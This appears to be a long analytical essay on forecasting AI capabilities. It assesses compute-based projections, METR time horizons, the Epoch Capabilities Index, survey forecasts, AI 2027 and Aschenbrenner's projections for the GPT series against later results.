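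The 2-point figure is the gap between the share of models that fell below the boundary and the 98% target, not an error in predicted scores. Even a boundary set far too high would miss the target by only 2 points, because at most 100% of models can fall below it. Across all six benchmarks, the gap averaged 2.2 points for the fitted curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On a stricter measure, which also counts how far each score is from the boundary, the curve's error was about a fifth lower than the flat line's. Compute therefore improves the projection, but less than the headline result suggests.

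Zhang and colleagues also checked new models only within the compute range of the earlier models. This tests whether a boundary still holds after a few months of new methods, but it doesn't test a projection to a model larger than any in the data. Finnveden's checks and OpenAI's forecasts are more relevant to such projections.

In a second fit, based on model size and date, the best models with 13 billion parameters rose from about 3% on the hardest MATH problems at the start of the data to 94% at the end, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of this gain may come from training small models on more data, which raises compute without changing size. Still, anyone who had used the early scores to predict how large a model must be to solve competition problems would again have been far off.

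### When to trust a projection by compute

A compute projection is most reliable when the next model will use the same recipe as the models used to fit the curve. OpenAI could arrange this for GPT-4 by training the smaller models itself. Outsiders can look for signs that the recipe is changing, such as a new kind of training data or a model that spends longer on each answer. Some forecasters try to account for better algorithms by projecting effective compute, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did for the GPT series in 2024, but they then have to forecast algorithmic improvements too.

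The forecaster also needs to know how much compute each model used. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. An outside estimate of compute that is wrong by a factor of three is off by about half an order of magnitude, and PaLM used only 0.9 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-3. With errors that large, a forecaster can't tell whether a model is on the curve because the curve is right or because the estimate is wrong.

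Scores should also be well away from both chance and the maximum. Scores near chance show almost no trend to fit a curve to. In the GPT-3 data, scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words did not improve across the smaller models and then rose very quickly, so a forecaster who had only the smaller models' scores would have projected no progress.

Near the maximum score, small errors have a large effect on log-odds. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense. If the highest achievable score is 100%, its normalised score is 94%. If faulty questions limit the maximum to 97%, its normalised score is 98%. The difference in log-odds is about 1.0, as much as the increase from 20% to 40% in the earlier example.

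## Projecting by date, and how such forecasts have scored

A forecaster who can't find out how much compute a future model will use can still project what the best model from any developer will do by a given date. To do this, they take the record holder at each date, from any series, and extend the trend. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on METR's software tasks, according to akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day, more than doubled GPT-5.2's time horizon, a jump that someone following only the GPT series would have missed.

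A forecaster who projects by date does not predict which developer will reach a given capability level first. This method also requires a scale that lasts for years, and most benchmarks saturate too soon.

### How the ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

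score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. If the slope is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%, and one two units more capable scores 88%. These scores follow the same log-odds curve, applied here to many benchmarks at once.

The team looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models scored on different tests can still be compared if other models were scored on both tests. The formula uses only differences between C and D, so adding the same number to every C and D would leave the predicted scores unchanged. To fix the scale, the team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. They left release dates and compute out of the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

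On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, lower than the company's earlier o1, which scores 2.28. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the same method but different units.

A single capability score hides differences between benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses pictures. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of "better", whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat. On the ECI, equal steps mean equal changes in log-odds on a given benchmark. That is enough for forecasting benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that equal steps are equally useful.

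### The three-year forecast and its backtest

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress at that rate, so ignoring who made them introduced little error.

They then made what they called a naive forecast. Three more years at 0.55 units a year would add 1.65 units by October 2028, although they wrote 1.8 in their chart's caption. They put the resulting level at about 4.4.

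To give that number a meaning, they compared capabilities with METR's time horizons and fitted a conversion:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The forecast's reported time horizon is 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. But putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours, or 11 weeks around the clock. The conversion is very sensitive to small changes. The gap between 1.65 and 1.8 units alone makes the time horizon 1.7 times longer, so I would treat any figure in weeks as a rough guide at best.

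For a backtest, the team fitted a line to the data up to September 2024 and compared it with the following year's results. The line was slightly too low. The team chose that date because OpenAI's o1 came out that month and every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which made it about the hardest test they could give the method. The small miss is encouraging, but a one-year test is only weak evidence that a three-year forecast will hold.

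They also searched the whole record for a change of pace and found one in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for calling a change an acceleration. Their detector raised false alarms in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration. But METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time, which makes a false alarm less likely here.

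Over three years, the older rate adds 1.06 units, the average rate 1.65 and the newer rate 2.07. By the team's conversion, the newer rate would give a time horizon about 40 times as long as the older rate would.

The pace may have changed again since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI helping with the research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending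 and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

The estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. A forecaster should therefore decide whether a forecast date refers to a model's release or to the end of its training.

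### How METR fits a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon that METR now uses. METR averages the times of the people who complete a task, runs each model on it, currently six times, and fits

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%.

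The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is small, the 80% horizon can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%.

Neither figure measures how long a model can work unattended, because models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

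METR's exponential trend is a straight line through the logarithm of the record holders' horizons against their release dates:

log h = β₀ + β₁ × date

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by β₁. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at about seven months for the period since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228, and recalculated the trend.

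| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. The other rows show how much the forecast depends on the trend line's start date. Over two years, the rate since 2019 gives about 13-fold growth, while the rate since 2024 gives almost 300-fold.

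### Seven months against four

A forecaster in March 2025 could have chosen either the seven-month doubling time or the four-month one that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions as a possible new pace. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, which has a horizon of 60 minutes on the new tasks.

| Model | Released | Projected, doubling every 7 months | Projected, doubling every 4 months | Measured |
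|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 102 minutes | 152 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 146 minutes | 283 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 185 minutes | 428 minutes | 870 minutes, later about 720 |

METR lowered the last figure after correcting a statistical mistake in March 2026. Even against the corrected figure, the seven-month line was too low by a factor of nearly four within a year. The four-month line was also too low, but stayed within a factor of two of the corrected values. A longer record usually gives a steadier estimate, but here it gave a worse forecast because slower growth in the early years lowered the estimated rate.

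The measurements are rough too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. When METR changed its tasks, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. At a doubling time of four months, a 55% rise equals about two and a half months of progress.

A forecast for a related trend was exceeded even sooner. Researchers had estimated the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning, and from data up to April 2026 they forecast that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put GPT-6 Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test.

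*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, predicted that growth would return from its fast pace to the earlier, slower one in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizeable share of their compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR's tasks soon became too easy, so they couldn't properly test this prediction.

### What happens above 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

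The logistic curve gives a reliable estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails some tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, that length is beyond the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot. The expanded test has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them and relied on estimates for the others. A model with a reported horizon of 30 hours might therefore have a true horizon of 16 hours or 60, so the reported figure isn't reliable evidence of a slowdown or a speed-up.

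On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

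The original tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, which matters for anyone who extends the trend line to a whole job. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### The S-curve forecast of February 2026

METR rejects S-curves for its data because it has seen no slowing. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted shows why this matters:

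h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling. Well before the bend, σ(x) is almost equal to eˣ, so the curve is almost γ × e^(δ₂) × e^(δ₁ × date). Doubling γ and lowering δ₂ by 0.69 leaves this product unchanged. Early data therefore fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well, and the fitted ceiling depends on small errors in the latest few points.

Ge and colleagues placed the inflection point of their S-curve in June 2025. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at that point, and the record holders of the time had horizons of around 100 minutes, so the curve levels off at roughly three to four hours. The last of the 15 models in their data is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes. METR had already published a longer horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, though with a very wide interval.

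The preprint is dated 5 February 2026, the day Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. That month, METR estimated their time horizons at 14.5 and 6.5 hours respectively, both well above the ceiling. The new tasks can't explain the gap, since they had raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%.

The preprint's second model, which gives reasoning its own S-curve, stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, so February's results don't count against it. Indirect evidence since July points to continued growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

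Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They had tested their curves only on the data they fitted them to. They asked others to check which model did better as new results arrived, and the simple S-curve failed that check within weeks.

### Schrittwieser's full working day

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended METR's trend in a blog post called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He forecast that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. He didn't specify a success rate, and whether the forecast counts as correct depends on which rate is used.

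| Measure | Best result | Eight hours by mid-2026? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | About 12 hours in February 2026, at least 16 by May | Yes, months early |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | About 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview | No, about one doubling short |
| OpenAI's real research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% success in March, 35% in October | No, even at 50% |

An employer would probably care most about the last row, because a model that finishes a day's work correctly one time in three needs a lot of checking. But Schrittwieser was extrapolating METR's chart, which normally shows the 50% horizon, and his forecast was right on that measure, although many people had thought it absurdly fast.

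He also forecast that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. This is harder to grade because he didn't specify which industries count or who decides what a match is.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers from 421 respondents, most of them fairly junior. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group leaned towards expecting fast progress.

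OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and this changed some of the starting scores. They appear in brackets.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
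| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two. It was much more accurate than assuming no change from the post-o3 starting scores. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median missed by 7, 20, 13 and 1 points, while assuming no change would have missed by 9, 47, 48 and 17.

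The respondents' 80% intervals also contained the benchmark outcomes about 81% of the time on average, a much better result than Carlini's readers managed. However, fewer than half of the respondents gave intervals, and five outcomes in a single year are too few to show that respondents would do as well again.

Respondents forecast revenue and public concern less accurately than benchmark scores. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, partly because the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even with the correct figure of $6.4 billion, tripling it, the top of the range of growth rates that many respondents used, gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8. Public concern about technology rose much less than forecast.

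The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what answering 50% each time would have scored.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at predicting benchmark results than people who expected such machines later. A forecaster's one-year record is therefore weak evidence about which of their longer forecasts to believe.

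### How AI 2027 has done

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems take over more and more AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, a development the scenario put two years away would take just over three years.

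There were early signs of this. The scenario used a superexponential line, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. *tdko's shortform* noted that the line reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Closing the gap would have taken more than three doublings in under five months.

By late 2026, people disagreed about whether AI progress was ahead of the scenario or behind it. According to thezvi, a twofold speed-up of research at Anthropic would be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the scenario overestimates the length of tasks AI can do in practice by a factor of more than 100. In his adjusted data from inside the companies, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew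 far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

These claims can all be true because they concern different things. The scenario's line was for METR-style software tasks, and Naam acknowledges that its authors expected a gap between such tasks and real work. METR had estimated that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster than the people it timed. Naam's comparison with METR-based estimates gives gaps of 33 and 41 times, so even a tenfold correction would account for only part of the difference.

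### Trend lines against expert judgement

The AI Futures Project claims that extrapolating trends has a better record than relying on intuition. It called METR's chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. Several results support the claim:

- The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected far too little progress on MATH.
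- The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.
- Epoch AI thinks the survey's respondents missed on Cybench partly because they reasoned from how hard the test seemed and didn't extend its existing trend.
- According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the work by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

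All of these show that judgement was too cautious, but not that a trend line would have been accurate. The trend in model size implied that MATH would take 10³⁵ parameters, a much worse forecast than that of Steinhardt's contest. The seven-month line was too low, the superexponential line in *AI 2027* was too high, and the S-curve was too low within weeks. People can usually find a trend that worked in hindsight, so a fair test compares judgement with the line a forecaster would have chosen beforehand.

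Direct comparisons of panel forecasts with fitted trend lines are mostly missing. Such a comparison would need forecasts from both on the same questions, made on the same day and with full probability ranges, and someone to score them. Some questions would also need to look several years ahead and some to cover real work, because most of the evidence covers about a year of benchmark scores. Many experts look at trends before they answer, so the two methods are hard to separate.

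FrontierMath is a small example of how such a test might go for a new benchmark. Within a month of the benchmark's release, o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. A straight line through those two scores passes 100% the following spring. Epoch's analyst had thought 75% by the end of 2025 was plausible, based on the difficulty of the problems. The survey's median forecast was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

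## Judging published projections of the GPT series

The best-known projection of the GPT series relies almost entirely on trend lines. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that there would be another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school child and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. He thought another leap of that size could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

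Aschenbrenner's inference is broadly the same as expecting DALL-E 4 to repeat the success of DALL-E 2. But he also asked what had caused the leap and whether those causes would continue, which makes his forecast much easier to check.

### Aschenbrenner's sum

Training compute is the easiest part to measure. Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. He put the total increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He thought 2 more orders of magnitude were very likely by the end of 2027, on a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and that 3 were plausible, on one costing $100 billion or more.

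Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. In image recognition, where researchers published most of their methods, the compute needed for a given result fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by 1 to 2 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and expected a further reduction of 1 to 3 by the end of 2027.

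He used the word "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Past examples include writing out its reasoning, using tools and learning from human ratings of its answers. He expected that models would next learn to absorb an employer's documents like a new recruit, think about one problem for the equivalent of months, and operate a computer.

| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
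|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (both together) | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | No figure: from raw model to chatbot | No figure: from chatbot to something like a remote employee |

Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 orders of magnitude is a little generous. If algorithms supply 2, compute has to supply 3, which he called only plausible. With the 2 he considered very likely, the total would be 4, less than the leap he expected to repeat. His yearly rates, half an order of magnitude each from compute and algorithms, add up to 4.8 over the 4.8 years between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027. The leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took only 4.1 years, so even on his own numbers the series would be moving somewhat more slowly than before.

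### Why he counted effective compute

A forecaster who counts effective compute doesn't have to guess what OpenAI will call its models. Effective compute also puts more efficient methods and larger clusters on one scale, so a method that needs a tenth of the compute counts the same as a cluster ten times larger.

Another of Aschenbrenner's reasons concerns when AGI might arrive. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI would take, so he argued that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude instead of years. Suppose AGI needs anywhere from 0 to 15 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4, with every value equally likely. Gaining 5 by the end of 2027 would then give a one-in-three chance of AGI by then. At the pace of Moore's law, which Aschenbrenner put at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade, ten more years would add at most 10 percentage points.

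He expected growth to slow sharply after the early 2030s. By then a training cluster might cost $1 trillion, about the most the economy could afford, and chip designers would have used up the one-time gains from specializing chips for AI. He wrote that if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it could be a long way off.

These projections assume that equal increases in effective compute bring equal gains in ability. Aschenbrenner cited scaling laws and OpenAI's successful forecast of GPT-4's coding results, and GPT-4's scores had also matched Finnveden's curve, though on only four benchmarks. These results support the claim that scores keep rising with compute, but they don't show what score a model needs before it can do a person's job.

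### Objections to the sum

Critics quickly objected to the school-age scale. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an essay for the website Lawfare, pointed out that high school students can learn to drive and don't usually invent court cases for a legal brief. But GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few students can, so a single age can't summarize its mix of strengths and weaknesses.

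Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison was "difficult and flawed", but still found it informative, and he blamed most of GPT-4's gaps on hobbling. Ages describe the past leap vividly, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the next one. A preschooler and a high school student are about 13 years apart, and 13 more years of age don't bring a second improvement of the same size.

Kannegieter also argued that language models can't reason. His evidence included the ARC puzzles, on which the best model in July 2024 scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Later results have weakened that evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series. ARC Prize, which runs the test, got that score using OpenAI's own tools for managing context, and got 62.7% with its standard set-up.

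Other critics objected that unhobbling has no unit. A forecaster can count FLOP and express a better algorithm as the FLOP it saves at a fixed level of performance. Unhobbling could be expressed as the extra training compute needed for the same improvement, but that amount changes with the task. By Aschenbrenner's own figures, written-out reasoning was equivalent to more than 10 times the compute in mathematics, while training on human ratings was equivalent to more than 100 times the compute when people judged which answers they preferred. He conceded that such gains are hard to put on a common scale and left them out of his total.

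This matters because unhobbling is supposed to turn the chatbot into a worker. His closest evidence to a measurement comes from the board game Hex, where about 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace 1 order of magnitude of training compute. If the same ratio held for language models, going from minutes of thought to months (4 orders of magnitude) would replace about 3 orders of magnitude of training compute. But every game of Hex has a clear winner, whereas it is often unclear whether a month of research has succeeded.

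Training data might also run short. Aschenbrenner noted that Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large collection of web text held about 30 trillion without duplicates. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He saw "a very real chance things stall out", but expected developers to find ways for models to learn from their own practice. His example was AlphaGo, Google's Go program, which first imitated expert games and then improved by playing against itself.

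Kannegieter replied that a game of Go ends in a clear win or loss, while most work has no such clear result. He added that experts never write down much of what they know, so it can't become training data. Both men were partly right. Developers found a way to train models through practice, but it has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. METR's November 2026 update found models weaker at work that requires judgment.

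### What OpenAI built after GPT-4

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a simpler projection than Aschenbrenner's. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 he said he expected GPT-5 to differ from GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 differed from GPT-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is tempering expectations for GPT-5* reports a more cautious statement, in which he said that OpenAI still had a lot of work to do but that he expected "a significant leap forward".

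The next version number, however, was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that it had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The trend in *Situational Awareness*, half an order of magnitude a year, implied about 9.5 times as much compute by then, so OpenAI was on schedule.

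Many users were underwhelmed by GPT-4.5 anyway. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* quotes OpenAI's own documentation calling it "not a frontier model". Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports that it ranked in the middle on most coding and technical tests, and that most people in Karpathy's polls preferred the writing of the smaller GPT-4o. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its price as 15 times GPT-4o's for input and 10 times for output. Altman had warned people that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

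A tenfold increase in training compute shouldn't have produced the improvement expected of a whole version number. OpenAI had historically raised training compute about 100-fold for each whole version, so a tenfold increase was half a version on a logarithmic scale, which fits the name GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow extrapolated the relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores and found GPT-4.5 on the trend or above it. GPT-4.5 looked weak mainly because developers had found cheaper ways to improve a model.

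These cheaper methods also explain GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was probably the first numbered GPT to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. The explanation goes as follows:

1. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training.
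2. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made extra post-training much more valuable. A developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance.
3. In Epoch AI's illustration, $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training became $20 million and $2 million, a ninefold saving.
4. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more training data and more time. Competitors were pressing, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding.

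The figures are rough, and the saving depends on the benchmark and covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI also suspects that OpenAI originally meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. If so, 2024 forecasts of "GPT-5" were about the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5.

Aschenbrenner's projection had mixed results. His compute trend implied about 16 times GPT-4's compute by August 2025, and GPT-5 fell short of that. But he had also suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to correct their own errors and think for longer, and three months later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Unhobbling made up for the missing compute. That was a good prediction, but the projection is hard to refute, because unhobbling has no unit and so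 can be used to account for a shortfall of any size.

### Whether the second leap was smaller

GPT-5's release persuaded many commentators that progress had slowed. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of his New Yorker article, Newport called the model "just fine". In his account, GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because OpenAI pretrained larger models on more text. When this approach began to produce smaller gains, companies turned to post-training, which improves a model at particular kinds of tasks. He compared this shift to tuning existing cars after failing to build better ones.

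Epoch AI compared the leaps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on benchmarks and found dramatic gains in both. Few benchmarks are useful for comparing all three models, because most of those on which GPT-3 scored above a trivial level were saturated before GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI therefore chose different benchmarks for each leap, looking for ones that were widely cited at the time and that the earlier model struggled with, and compared the gains in percentage points. Some of GPT-4's scores came from later, improved versions, which makes the gain to GPT-5 look smaller than it was.

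This method suits judging how impressive each leap seemed, but it is biased towards finding that both were large. A new model is likely to show a big gain on a widely discussed benchmark that the old model fails. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5's leap wasn't small, but much weaker evidence that the two leaps were equally large.

Time horizons avoid some of this problem because they have no maximum score. On METR's figures at the time, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second increase was smaller, but it took 29 months instead of 34, so the rate of growth did not slow. The horizon doubled every 6.6 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (5.2 doublings) and every 6.2 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (4.6 doublings).

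METR's revised tasks of January 2026 reverse the order of the two gains. GPT-4 is now at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, a gain of about 60 times, while GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 falls to 23 times. The comparison with GPT-3 is uneven because its 9-second estimate comes from the earlier set of tasks, but the reversal does show that a forecaster shouldn't read much into the difference between 36 and 25.

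If the leaps were similar, people's disappointment needs another explanation. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that people judged the two leaps against different baselines. Early ChatGPT users went straight from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and METR's time-horizon estimate rose from 36 seconds to five minutes. By 2025, developers were releasing new models almost monthly, and people compared GPT-5 with rivals a few months old. If a 25-fold gain arrives in eight equal steps, each step is only about 1.5-fold. The leap would also have looked larger if OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to the reasoning model it announced in December 2024.

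Saturation also hid some of the improvement. A New Scientist journalist who had written that GPT-5's gains were smaller on many benchmarks gave Obsolete the example of HumanEval, a coding test. GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-5 gained only 26 points over GPT-4, but it cut the failure rate by four-fifths. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder coding test with more room for improvement, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

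Newport's narrower claim holds up better. Most of these measurements come from programming and mathematics, which post-training had targeted, so they can't rule out slower progress elsewhere. Obsolete also accepts that benchmarks may be weak evidence of performance on real work. It cites METR research in which code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work to be usable.

### GPT-6 Astra and the year that remains

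Newport and Epoch AI gave different reasons for GPT-5's modest size that lead to different forecasts. If pretraining had stopped working, as Newport suggested, OpenAI had little reason to return to it. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had only postponed it. Post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months, but that could continue for little more than a year before post-training used a large share of the whole compute budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

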